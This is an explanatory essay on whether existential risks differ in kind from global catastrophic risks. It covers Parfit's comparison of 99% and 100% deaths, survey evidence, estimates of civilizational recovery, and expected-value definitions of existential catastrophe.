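# Global Catastrophic Risk and Existential Risk: Does Recoverability Make a Difference in Kind?

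## The two definitions and Parfit's comparison

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct early, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its potential, meaning the good futures that were open to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in 2002, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, whereas Europe recovered from the Black Death, and a world that had lost most of its people might recover too. Philosophers disagree about whether this permanence makes existential catastrophes different in kind from other disasters or just much larger, and the answer affects how much to spend on preventing existential catastrophes.

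### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, set probability aside and sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly members of that group would fare, and is either endurable or terminal. Together these give six categories of risk, and existential risks are those that are terminal for all of humankind and its successors.

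| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom uses recovery to distinguish endurable risks from terminal ones. A risk is endurable if people can "either recover from the damage or find ways of coping with the fallout". It is terminal if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of the life they aspired to. For a single person, death is terminal, but so is a life sentence or permanent brain damage. That people recover only from endurable disasters therefore follows from his definitions, not from observing disasters.

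Bostrom's examples show how much this differs from counting deaths. He classes a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable. He calls both "extremely horrible" and adds that they could be terminal locally, for persecuted groups, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. He classes as terminal a society that survives the collapse of modern civilization but never regains present levels of technology, even though its people might live in reasonable contentment for as long as the species lasts. He calls this a "crunch", a future in which human life goes on but can never develop into something more capable. Similarly, a global dictatorship is endurable if it lasts ten years but terminal if it is permanent, even if it treats its subjects the same from day to day in both cases.

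The technologically stranded society is coping in the ordinary sense, but Bostrom doesn't count its situation as endurable, so his test must be whether people keep their long-run prospects. This matches his formal definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

### Where the two categories overlap

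In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the wider term, "global catastrophic risk", loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and concede that it "lacks a sharp definition". As a rough guide, they consider a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake, too small to count. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses counts, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the term vague between those points. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and humanity survived all those on their partial list, which includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

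A global catastrophe is defined by the damage it does, regardless of what happens afterwards, so extinction is also a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. When people contrast the two terms, they usually mean the difference between global catastrophes that humanity could recover from and those it couldn't.

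Existential risks do not all fit neatly within the category of global catastrophic risks, because a permanent loss of potential might kill very few people. For example, a tyrannical world government could take power without a war and keep it forever. Bostrom and Cirkovic list worldwide tyranny among their candidates for global catastrophe, so this case still fits, though hardly because of its death toll. If technological progress instead stopped for good while everyone went on living about as well as today, counting deaths or economic damage would not capture the loss, and it would be a catastrophe, if at all, only by comparison with what might have been.

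Later definitions kept the idea but changed the wording. In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom specified that the extinction must be "premature" and the lost potential must be for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord later shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats these two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord can leave out extinction because it destroys humanity's potential anyway, and his "humanity" includes our successors. The word "premature" matters because all life in the universe will end eventually, and that would not count as a failure. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilization,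 or a world with civilization intact but in a terrible form.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who later taught Ord, argued for setting extinction apart from other catastrophes well before Bostrom's paper. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to find the step from peace to 99% greater than the step from 99% to 100%. He thought the second step was "very much greater", as quoted in The New York Review of Books, because killing the last 1% also destroys the whole future of humanity.

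Parfit's judgment depends on at least three premises. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would have to recover their long-run prospects as well as their industry. The future would have to be very large and good. And losing that future would have to matter morally, even though the people who would have lived in it would never exist.

A little arithmetic shows how these fit together. Let *N* be the number of people alive now and *F* the number of good lives still to come if peace holds. Let *r* be the share of *F* that survivors of the 99% war would, on average, still bring about. Treat every life as worth the same. Then:

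- Going from peace to 99% dead costs 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*.
- Going from 99% to 100% dead costs 0.01*N* + *rF*.

The second loss exceeds the first when (2*r* − 1)*F* is greater than 0.98*N*. For *F*, we can use Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ lives, which Schubert, Caviola and Faber quote in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). A population of one billion would produce about that many lives over a billion years if each life lasted a century. That time span is consistent with Bostrom and Cirkovic's estimate that complex life on Earth has another 0.9 to 1.5 billion years. With *N* at about eight billion, the deaths of everyone now alive barely affect the comparison, and Parfit is right as long as *r* is at least slightly above one half.

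But the size of the future matters less to Parfit's comparison than one might expect. Once *F* is huge, the ratio of the second loss to the first is close to *r*/(1 − *r*), which doesn't depend on *F*. If survivors would keep 90% of humanity's prospects, the last one percent of deaths causes about nine times as great a loss as the first 99%. If they would keep half, the two losses are about equal. If they would keep less than half, Parfit's ordering reverses, because the 99% war would already have destroyed most of the future. His comparison therefore depends heavily on recovery, which is an uncertain empirical matter.

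### Whose loss is it?

The premise that philosophers dispute is the one about moral weight. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't deprived of anything. *F* then gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the deaths of 99% of the population to compare with the deaths of the last 1%, or about 7.9 billion people against 80 million. The majority answer that Parfit predicted would be correct, since the first loss is 99 times as large as the second.

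Someone who rejects Parfit's verdict by discounting future lives must give them a weight of zero, or very nearly zero. If survivors would keep 90% of humanity's prospects and 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a weight of about one millionth is enough to restore the verdict. With a trillion lives at stake, the required weight is still only about one percent. Mild doubts about the importance of future people are therefore not enough to reject the verdict. One must hold that preventing a good life from starting is no loss at all, or refuse to add up lives in this way.

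That view is coherent, but it faces a difficulty that Parfit himself set out in the same book. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If the present generation depletes the planet's resources, everyone alive in three centuries may owe their existence to that policy. If their lives are worth living, then on a strict person-affecting view the policy has made none of them worse off. Most people find this hard to accept. Defenders have modified the view in response, and the modified versions needn't agree about extinction. Greaves says only that a person-affecting approach has less clear implications for the badness of extinction than a view that sums everyone's welfare. She adds two further sources of doubt. Some theories give reducing suffering far higher priority than creating happiness, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to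 humanity would be a net gain.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, instead attack the word "potential". They argue that the field's main definitions carry the values of a small group, which they call the techno-utopian approach: a belief in using technology to move beyond the human condition, a morality that maximizes total well-being, and a belief that the far future matters most. Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's 2013 scheme counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so it puts this world in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Ord's definition looks more neutral, since he wants humanity to work out what its potential is during a long period of reflection, once it is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify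 threats to this potential before it has been specified.

As evidence that these values are unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group than those who want to maximize total well-being. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them male. They grant that unpopularity doesn't make a view false, but they worry about letting a few people's values guide decisions about risks that everyone shares.

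The charge is strong against permanent stagnation, where whether anything bad has happened depends almost entirely on what one hoped for. It is much weaker against extinction, which Cremer and Kemp themselves say most people would agree is bad. But people can agree on that without agreeing with Parfit. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future people from being born. On that account, the deaths of the last one percent of people aren't obviously the worst part of extinction.

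They also call the split between existential and merely catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary", arguing that nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to say which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. This is a fair complaint about forecasting, but a collapse that ends in recovery could still differ from one that never does, even if people can't tell in advance which one they are facing.

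Greaves argues that people who doubt that extinction is so bad can still use the wider concept, because they will probably regard some of the other items on the list as catastrophes on the relevant scale, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover made possible by advanced technology. They would just need a benchmark other than extinction for how bad an event must be. This works well for people whose main concern is suffering, who may consider permanent tyranny the worst case of all, but less well for people with a strict person-affecting view. The subjects of the dictatorship five centuries later would not have existed without it, so unless their lives are worse than nothing, it is as hard to identify a victim on that view as it was with the wasted resources.

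### Do people share Parfit's judgment?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber, three psychologists then at Oxford, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst (83% of the British control group) then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

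Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Participants given a "salience" version read a reminder to think about long-term consequences and a note that survivors might recover. Those given a "utopia" version read that humanity, if it survived, would recover and go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

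| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed right about most people, by a wide margin. The rise in the zebra version suggests that sympathy for the immediate human victims makes people more likely to give the other answer. The sterilization result supports this in Britain, but in the American sample it fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The salience result suggests that many people weren't thinking about the long run.

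The utopia version is the most informative because it comes close to telling participants that two of Parfit's premises are facts, namely that humanity recovers and that the future is long and good. Once people accept those, most of them side with Parfit. They may not accept his moral premise, that it is bad when happy people never come to exist. The same version also told participants that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, and some may have been reacting to that. The American and Chinese surveys in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also suggest this. Among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. And when Schubert and colleagues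 asked 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the neutral midpoint.

Schubert and colleagues also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They take this as a hint that careful thought favours Parfit, but it is at most a hint, because people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. The 86% figure for people devoted to reducing existential risk is even weaker evidence. It comes from 28 participants, whom the researchers recruited through a newsletter and online groups for people who work on or care about such causes. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument already.

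### Three senses of "difference in kind"

The claim that existential catastrophes differ in kind from other global catastrophes can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who say that global catastrophic risk and existential risk differ in kind may mean that they differ by definition. This is trivially true, because Bostrom defined existential catastrophes as permanent, so none is recoverable. But nothing follows from the definition about how much anyone should care about either risk.

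They may mean that the moral loss is different in kind. That claim relies on Parfit's comparison, and so on all three of his premises. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than another global catastrophe "depends very sensitively" on how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve. Even if those lives get full weight, the arithmetic above yields a ratio, such as nine to one, which is a difference in size.

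Or they may mean that the two call for different strategies. Societies have learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents largely by trial and error, improving their defences after each failure. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that this can't work for an existential catastrophe, because humanity would not recover and so could not apply the lesson next time. That holds on a person-affecting view as much as on Parfit's. It is a reason to act on foresight instead of experience, though it doesn't establish how many resources to devote to doing so.

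## How likely recovery is, and what it would restore

Parfit's ordering holds only if the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would keep more than half of humanity's prospects. They would have to stay alive, then rebuild industry, and then reach whatever future had been open before the war. "Recovery" usually means only the second step, the return of industrial civilization after a worldwide collapse.

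### Staying alive

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, studied the first stage in 2020. She imagined three disasters and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
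| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wider ruin, a more severe winter | Fairly unlikely |

By her estimate, the chance of extinction passes 50% only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors could live at first on the food and fuel the dead left behind, which would last longer if there were fewer survivors. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and many survivors would therefore know how to grow food.

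Rodriguez's confidence comes mostly from the expectation that survivors would be scattered. Suppose a disaster leaves eight million people in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but she finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out. The calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. She acknowledges that extinction would be more likely if one cause threatened them all at once, as a long nuclear winter might.

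Scattering can also hinder recovery. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, point out that survivors can found a lasting population only if they live close enough to one another to have children. They cite estimates of the smallest viable population ranging from 150 to 40,000, whereas Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000. Her rough calculation suggests that small groups could find each other across an area the size of England or Wales, unless fear of disease kept them apart.

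Other writers also doubt that the most likely disasters would kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), cites Xia and colleagues' estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but still considers direct extinction unlikely. Ord argues that even with 20°C of warming, people could survive without air conditioning in many coastal areas. So the case for survival is fairly strong, but Rodriguez's study deliberately left out the possibility that survivors might end up in permanent stagnation or dystopia.

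### Rebuilding industry

In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez guessed that rebuilding would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Natural hazards probably wouldn't end humanity in that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000. Over 2,000 years that comes to at most about 0.2%, though a small population would face a higher risk than this average.

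Survivors would have a head start over the people who first built industry, because they would know it was possible. Rodriguez says the world has about 120,000 libraries, and some of their books would stay legible for centuries in dry climates. Cities would contain large amounts of refined metal. There is still coal near the surface, and Rodriguez says one mine, which she recalls being in Montana, has more than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. Charcoal could replace some coal. Mined phosphorus would be scarce, but farmers managed without it for most of history.

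The population could also recover quickly. At the record growth rate of the 1960s, about 2.2% a year, a population that had lost 90% would regain its old size in roughly a century. Rodriguez's slower estimate, based on farming societies, is 240 years. Even that implies growth of nearly 1% a year, much faster than the world's population grew over most of the agricultural era, so it may be optimistic.

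The philosopher William MacAskill is similarly hopeful. He puts the probability of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. These estimates come from a note to his 2022 book on the long-term future, which Arepo (2025) quotes in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*.

Baum and colleagues are much less confident, and tentatively put the chance that a farming society would regain industry at about even. Industry has arisen independently only once, in Britain. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had advanced farming civilizations with large trading networks but never developed it. Some historians credit Britain's combination of expensive labour and cheap energy, others its scientific culture and institutions. If industry needed several of these at once, survivors might wait a very long time for the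 same combination. They would also start without the most easily mined coal and the richest ores, which people have already dug up. Rivers and scrap metal could make up for some of this, but Baum and colleagues still expect later civilizations to be smaller.

Industry arose only once, but this is weaker evidence against recovery than it seems because, as Baum and colleagues note, industry may have spread so fast that nobody else had time to invent it. The historians Beckstead (2015) consulted for *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* disagreed about whether industrialization was inevitable. David Christian thought some form of it was bound to come once people could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations, though he warned that most historians distrust claims of inevitability. Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual European culture that valued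 experiment, questioned authority and looked for practical uses for science. If Mokyr is right, survivors could have machines and manuals but lack the culture that produced them.

Rodriguez replies that survivors would form many different societies, and only one would need to take an interest in technology for it to get ahead of the others or push them to copy it. Her example is Japan, which long resisted foreign technology but modernized quickly after seeing other countries' warships. But Japan could send people abroad to study working factories, and after a worldwide collapse there would be none to visit.

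The optimists' estimates are also less consistent with each other than they seem. Rodriguez allows up to a couple of thousand years for rebuilding, but much of the head start would disappear sooner. Arepo estimates that much of the world's refined metal would corrode into scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. If survivors melted down their metal once a decade and lost 5% each time, half would be gone in about 130 years. Books would need copying to survive. A society that began rebuilding within a century or two would inherit a great deal, but after a thousand years there might be little left beyond the knowledge that industry had once existed. Baum and colleagues likewise think industry is most likely to return early, if it returns at all.

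Even odds therefore seem too low for a collapse in which some regions keep their schools and workshops, since people there would be repairing an industrial society rather than inventing one. But 95% seems hard to justify on the evidence of a single industrial revolution. The difference matters for Parfit's comparison. If regaining industry fully restored humanity's prospects, a 95% chance of recovery would make the last 1% of deaths about 19 times as great a loss as the first 99%, while even odds would make the two losses about equal.

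### What past disasters can tell us

Beckstead, a philosopher who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for precedents among the deadliest events on record.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| 1918 flu | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

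For the 1918 flu, ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a wider range, from 17.4 million deaths to 100 million.

None of these four events seems to have stopped the progress of civilization, but Beckstead thinks they settle little about how likely recovery is. Three of them killed no more than about 5% of people. The Black Death was far deadlier, but it came centuries before industry and modern science, so it doesn't show whether they would survive such a loss. The Second World War might also have ended differently, with lasting effects on political freedom.

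The epidemics that followed European colonization of the Americas are probably the closest match to Parfit's war in the proportion of people killed. Koch and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous population. But colonists were taking over the land at the same time, so nobody can say how those societies would have recovered if left alone. Rodriguez was struck by how quickly Hiroshima and Nagasaki restored basic services, with trains running again by about the second day, but those cities could get help from the rest of Japan.

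### Beckstead's multiplication

Beckstead used this lack of precedent to argue against concentrating almost entirely on extinction. He separates catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people from those that kill everyone, and avoids the labels "global catastrophic" and "existential" for them, because a catastrophe of the first kind could turn out to be existential too. His argument has four steps:

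1. Grant that what matters most is whether civilization eventually achieves a large part of its potential.
2. For almost every kind of risk, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He leaves advanced AI as a possible exception.
3. After such a catastrophe, civilization would probably recover, but there is some chance, which he calls highly uncertain, that it never fully would.
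4. Multiply the chance of the catastrophe by the chance of incomplete recovery. The result is roughly as large as the risk of direct extinction.

Beckstead gives no figures for this, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions and, if it happens, a 5% chance that civilization never recovers. The chance of losing humanity's future this way is then 0.5%. If the chance of direct extinction is also 0.5%, the two threats deserve equal weight, because the smaller catastrophe is 20 times as likely as extinction but has only a one-in-20 chance of being permanent.

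Multiplying the two numbers only works if they describe the same catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 400 million people, about 5% of the world, would be a catastrophe on Beckstead's scale, but industry would probably survive almost everywhere. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would all fail everywhere, even if half the world's population died. MacAskill's doubts about recovery concern far worse disasters, which are also rarer. Multiplying the frequency of the milder catastrophes by the non-recovery rate of the worst ones would exaggerate the risk, perhaps by a lot.

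Beckstead can reply that a catastrophe might do permanent damage without causing a collapse. Science, he suggests, needs enough researchers who can do original work, students to learn from them, inventors to apply the results, and institutions to fund the work. These are concentrated in relatively few places, so a disaster that hit those places hardest could stall research for decades or end it. During such a stall, people could still use existing weapons, because using a technology takes much less skill than inventing one. A second disaster might then kill a weakened humanity, or a dictatorship might take hold and later use new technology to make itself permanent. If scientific culture never returned, civilization might remain unable to settle space.

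A catastrophe could also change values. It might reverse the spread of democracy, religious tolerance and women's equality, which Beckstead regards as recent and poorly understood. A culture hostile to open societies could then spread worldwide and last, so that even a civilization that colonized the stars would fall well short of its potential. Peace between states might also break down. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a similar programme with later technology could be far more dangerous.

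Beckstead gives no probabilities for these possibilities. He also considers ways a catastrophe might help. For instance, it could set back industry more than science and social progress, so that people would be wiser by the time they faced dangerous technologies again. He judges that the harms outweigh such benefits, but says he can't fully justify this. His argument is strong enough to show that we shouldn't assume recovery is automatic. Whether the two risks are about equal depends on the chance of permanent damage, which nobody has measured.

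### Going through the dangerous period twice

Arepo, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Beckstead's question about recovery covers only part of the problem. A civilization that regained industry would then have to survive its own nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, as ours has to now. It would be back at the start of the dangerous period, and its prospects would depend on getting through it.

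Arepo's model uses a single formula, (1 − *r*)ᴺ, for the chance of reaching safety without a collapse. Arepo defines safety as spreading to other stars. Here *r* is the yearly risk of a collapse and *N* is the number of years still needed to reach safety. (Both letters had other meanings in the arithmetic on Parfit's wars.) In the most hopeful version, *r* is 0.1% and reaching safety takes 120 years from the first nuclear bombs. Eighty of those years have passed, so 40 remain, and our chance is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%.

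A later civilization would have to start from the beginning and would probably take longer, because we would already have used the resources that are easiest to get. Arepo multiplies the 120 years by a factor to represent this. A factor of 1.4 describes a world in which, say, nuclear power or scrap from our cities replaces most of what is missing. A factor of 16 describes a world that depends mainly on inefficient solar power or has several serious shortages at once.

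Extinction would reduce the 96% chance to zero. A collapse that leaves a successor with an 84% chance would reduce it by 12 percentage points, about an eighth of the loss from extinction.

| Progress after the collapse | Successor's chance | Loss, as a fraction of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times slower | 84% | about 0.12 |
| 4 times slower | 62% | about 0.35 |
| 16 times slower | 15% | about 0.85 |

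Parfit's ordering stands in the first two cases but reverses in the third, even though industry comes back.

Some of this loss would occur even if resources were not a problem. A successor that progressed exactly as fast as we did would still have only an 89% chance, because it would have to repeat the 80 dangerous years we have already survived. That repetition alone accounts for about 0.08 of the loss from extinction, or roughly two-thirds of the total in the mildest case. Michael Dickens commented on the essay that running short of resources and being exposed to further collapses are separate problems, and that the formula deals mostly with the second.

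Even the small fractions matter in Beckstead's multiplication. If *r* is 0.1%, the chance of a collapse in the next 40 years is about 4%. If a collapse is 0.12 times as bad as extinction, that 4% chance is as bad as a roughly 0.5% chance of extinction, even if recovery is guaranteed.

The fractions hold only if recovery is certain, which it isn't. If there were only a 90% chance of regaining industry, the loss in the middle case would rise from about 0.35 to 0.42. The fractions also include only one further attempt. If every failed civilization had a successor that was four times slower again, the middle-case loss would fall only slightly, to about 0.32, because the third civilization would have just a 15% chance.

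The inputs matter more than either assumption, and they are rough. Arepo gets the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed for a colony on Mars, which falls far short of reaching other stars. Arepo also says the slowdown is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. The 0.1% for *r* is the sum of published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Arepo also tries 1.6%, based mainly on how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis and in a later Soviet false alarm. Our own chance then drops to 52%, and a successor that was 1.4 times slower would have a chance of 6%. At that level of risk, repeating the 80 years would do nearly three-quarters as much damage as extinction, even without any shortage of resources.

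A collapse would be some evidence for the higher figure. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill illustrates this with two theories about a civilization at our level of technology. Under the first, which you think 90% likely, the chance of collapse within a century is 1%. Under the second, which you think 10% likely, it is 40%. Your overall estimate is then about 5%. If civilization does collapse, the second theory becomes 82% likely, and your estimate that a rebuilt civilization would also collapse within a century rises to 33%. MacAskill adds that more realistic starting assumptions would produce a smaller increase.

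Survivors of a nuclear war might also develop a strong culture against nuclear weapons, as Wiblin suggested to Rodriguez in their interview. If that cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, a successor civilization that progressed at a quarter of our speed would have a 79% chance of getting through instead of 62%.

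## Whether the line marks a kind or a degree

An existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss by definition, but estimates of recovery are probabilities. Someone living through the first winter after a nuclear war could see how many people had died, but not whether the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore treat evidence of severe damage and evidence that recovery would fail as separate matters that each need their own argument.

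Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) conclude in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that "potential isn't binary". In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we would want to avoid it for all the same reasons. But if humanity does escape, calling it one also seems wrong, because the loss wasn't permanent.

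Taking "potential" to mean the best future that is still possible doesn't rescue the definition. Greaves gives the example of a regime that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible under that regime, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, which can't be right.

### Value lost and expected value lost

Greaves describes two better approaches. One counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The takeover was existential if the regime never falls, and terrible but not existential if it falls after 20 years and humanity flourishes. People may have to wait a very long time to find out which it was, though they can still work to reduce the risk in the meantime. Oddly, if helping a stranger across the road changed who was born later, and so led to a permanent dictatorship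 a century on, helping would also count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this result may be harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

The other approach uses expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if some event C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

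E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

In words, the event must remove more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable. On this definition, a takeover with poor enough odds of escape is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if a lucky escape follows. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who also define existential catastrophe by expected value, call such an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

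### Secret lock-in

Expected value depends on whose probabilities are used, and Greaves illustrates the difficulty with a case she calls "secret lock-in". Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. In her example, a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this.

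Suppose the public gives the resistance a 60% chance of success, then learns that the regime is permanent. Nearly all expected value disappears with the discovery, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only informed people of it. She proposes that we ask what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. We therefore imagine the public finding such evidence without any change in how permanent the regime is. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery causes no loss of expected value.

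This deals with the discovery but leaves a problem with the takeover. Greaves accepts that the verdict depends on whose evidence we use. If most people would have expected such a regime to crumble, then by their evidence the takeover removed only a modest part of the future's value and wasn't existential, but by the inner circle's evidence it was. She considers replacing evidence with objective chances, like a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The regime's chance of falling would then be close to zero from the start. But such chances depend on how finely we describe the world. Given a complete description of every particle, the actual future might have a probability of 1. Greaves prefers to use evidence, and grants that others could reasonably choose differently.

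### Where the label changes

With either kind of probability, the threshold α is a point on a continuous scale. Suppose a collapse leaves a chance *q* that humanity regains all its former prospects, and otherwise leaves nothing of value. On average, it destroys a fraction 1 − *q* of the future. If α is 50%, the collapse is an existential catastrophe only if *q* is below 50%. If α is 90%, *q* has to be below 10%.

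| Chance of full recovery (*q*) | Expected loss | Existential if α = 50%? | Existential if α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | No | No |
| 51% | 49% | No | No |
| 49% | 51% | Yes | No |
| 11% | 89% | Yes | No |
| 9% | 91% | Yes | Yes |

With α at 50%, lowering the chance of recovery from 51% to 49% changes the label but adds only two percentage points to the expected loss, while lowering it from 95% to 51% adds 44 points and does not change the label. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing the collapse needs to know the expected loss, and the label adds almost no useful information once that is known.

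One attraction of a 50% threshold is that Parfit's ordering reverses at the same point. But writers haven't settled on this figure. Ord, quoted in Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, leaves the threshold vague. He requires that "very little remains" of humanity's potential, which suggests a loss nearer 90%, and he includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. In the forum thread *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant regarded even a 10% loss as existential, and another thought some people would set the threshold at 30% or 50%.

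A smaller loss can count as an existential catastrophe when a larger one doesn't. If life under the regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown is worth nothing, the takeover destroys 99% of the future's expected value. If the last chance of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the value that was left. This second loss is only 1% of the expected value humanity had before the takeover, while a collapse that destroys 49% of that value doesn't qualify.

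### Arepo's case against "unrecoverable"

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that the idea of an unrecoverable state is superfluous. Ord himself expects that even an "unrecoverable" dystopia would end one day, and that humanity would then be more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential. A society that never regained advanced technology would stay on Earth until something killed it. In both cases, Arepo says, nearly all the loss comes from humanity dying out far sooner than if it had spread through space, and very little from the bad years beforehand. Arepo concludes that we could just talk about the risk of premature extinction.

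If "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is unlikely, then every setback belongs on the same scale, because every setback might change the chance of premature extinction. Arepo includes even the 2008 financial crisis. Sorting events into two categories saves no work, because we would still have to estimate how likely each event is, how much it raises the chance of extinction and how easily we could prevent it. Arepo would reserve sharp categories for differences like the one between plants and animals, not the one between mountains and hills.

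Arepo adds that on pessimistic assumptions our civilization already has poor prospects, so we might be in an "unrecoverable" state today. This is a problem for any definition based on how low the chance of success has fallen. It is less of a problem for Greaves's definition, which measures how much an event lowers humanity's prospects, however poor they already were.

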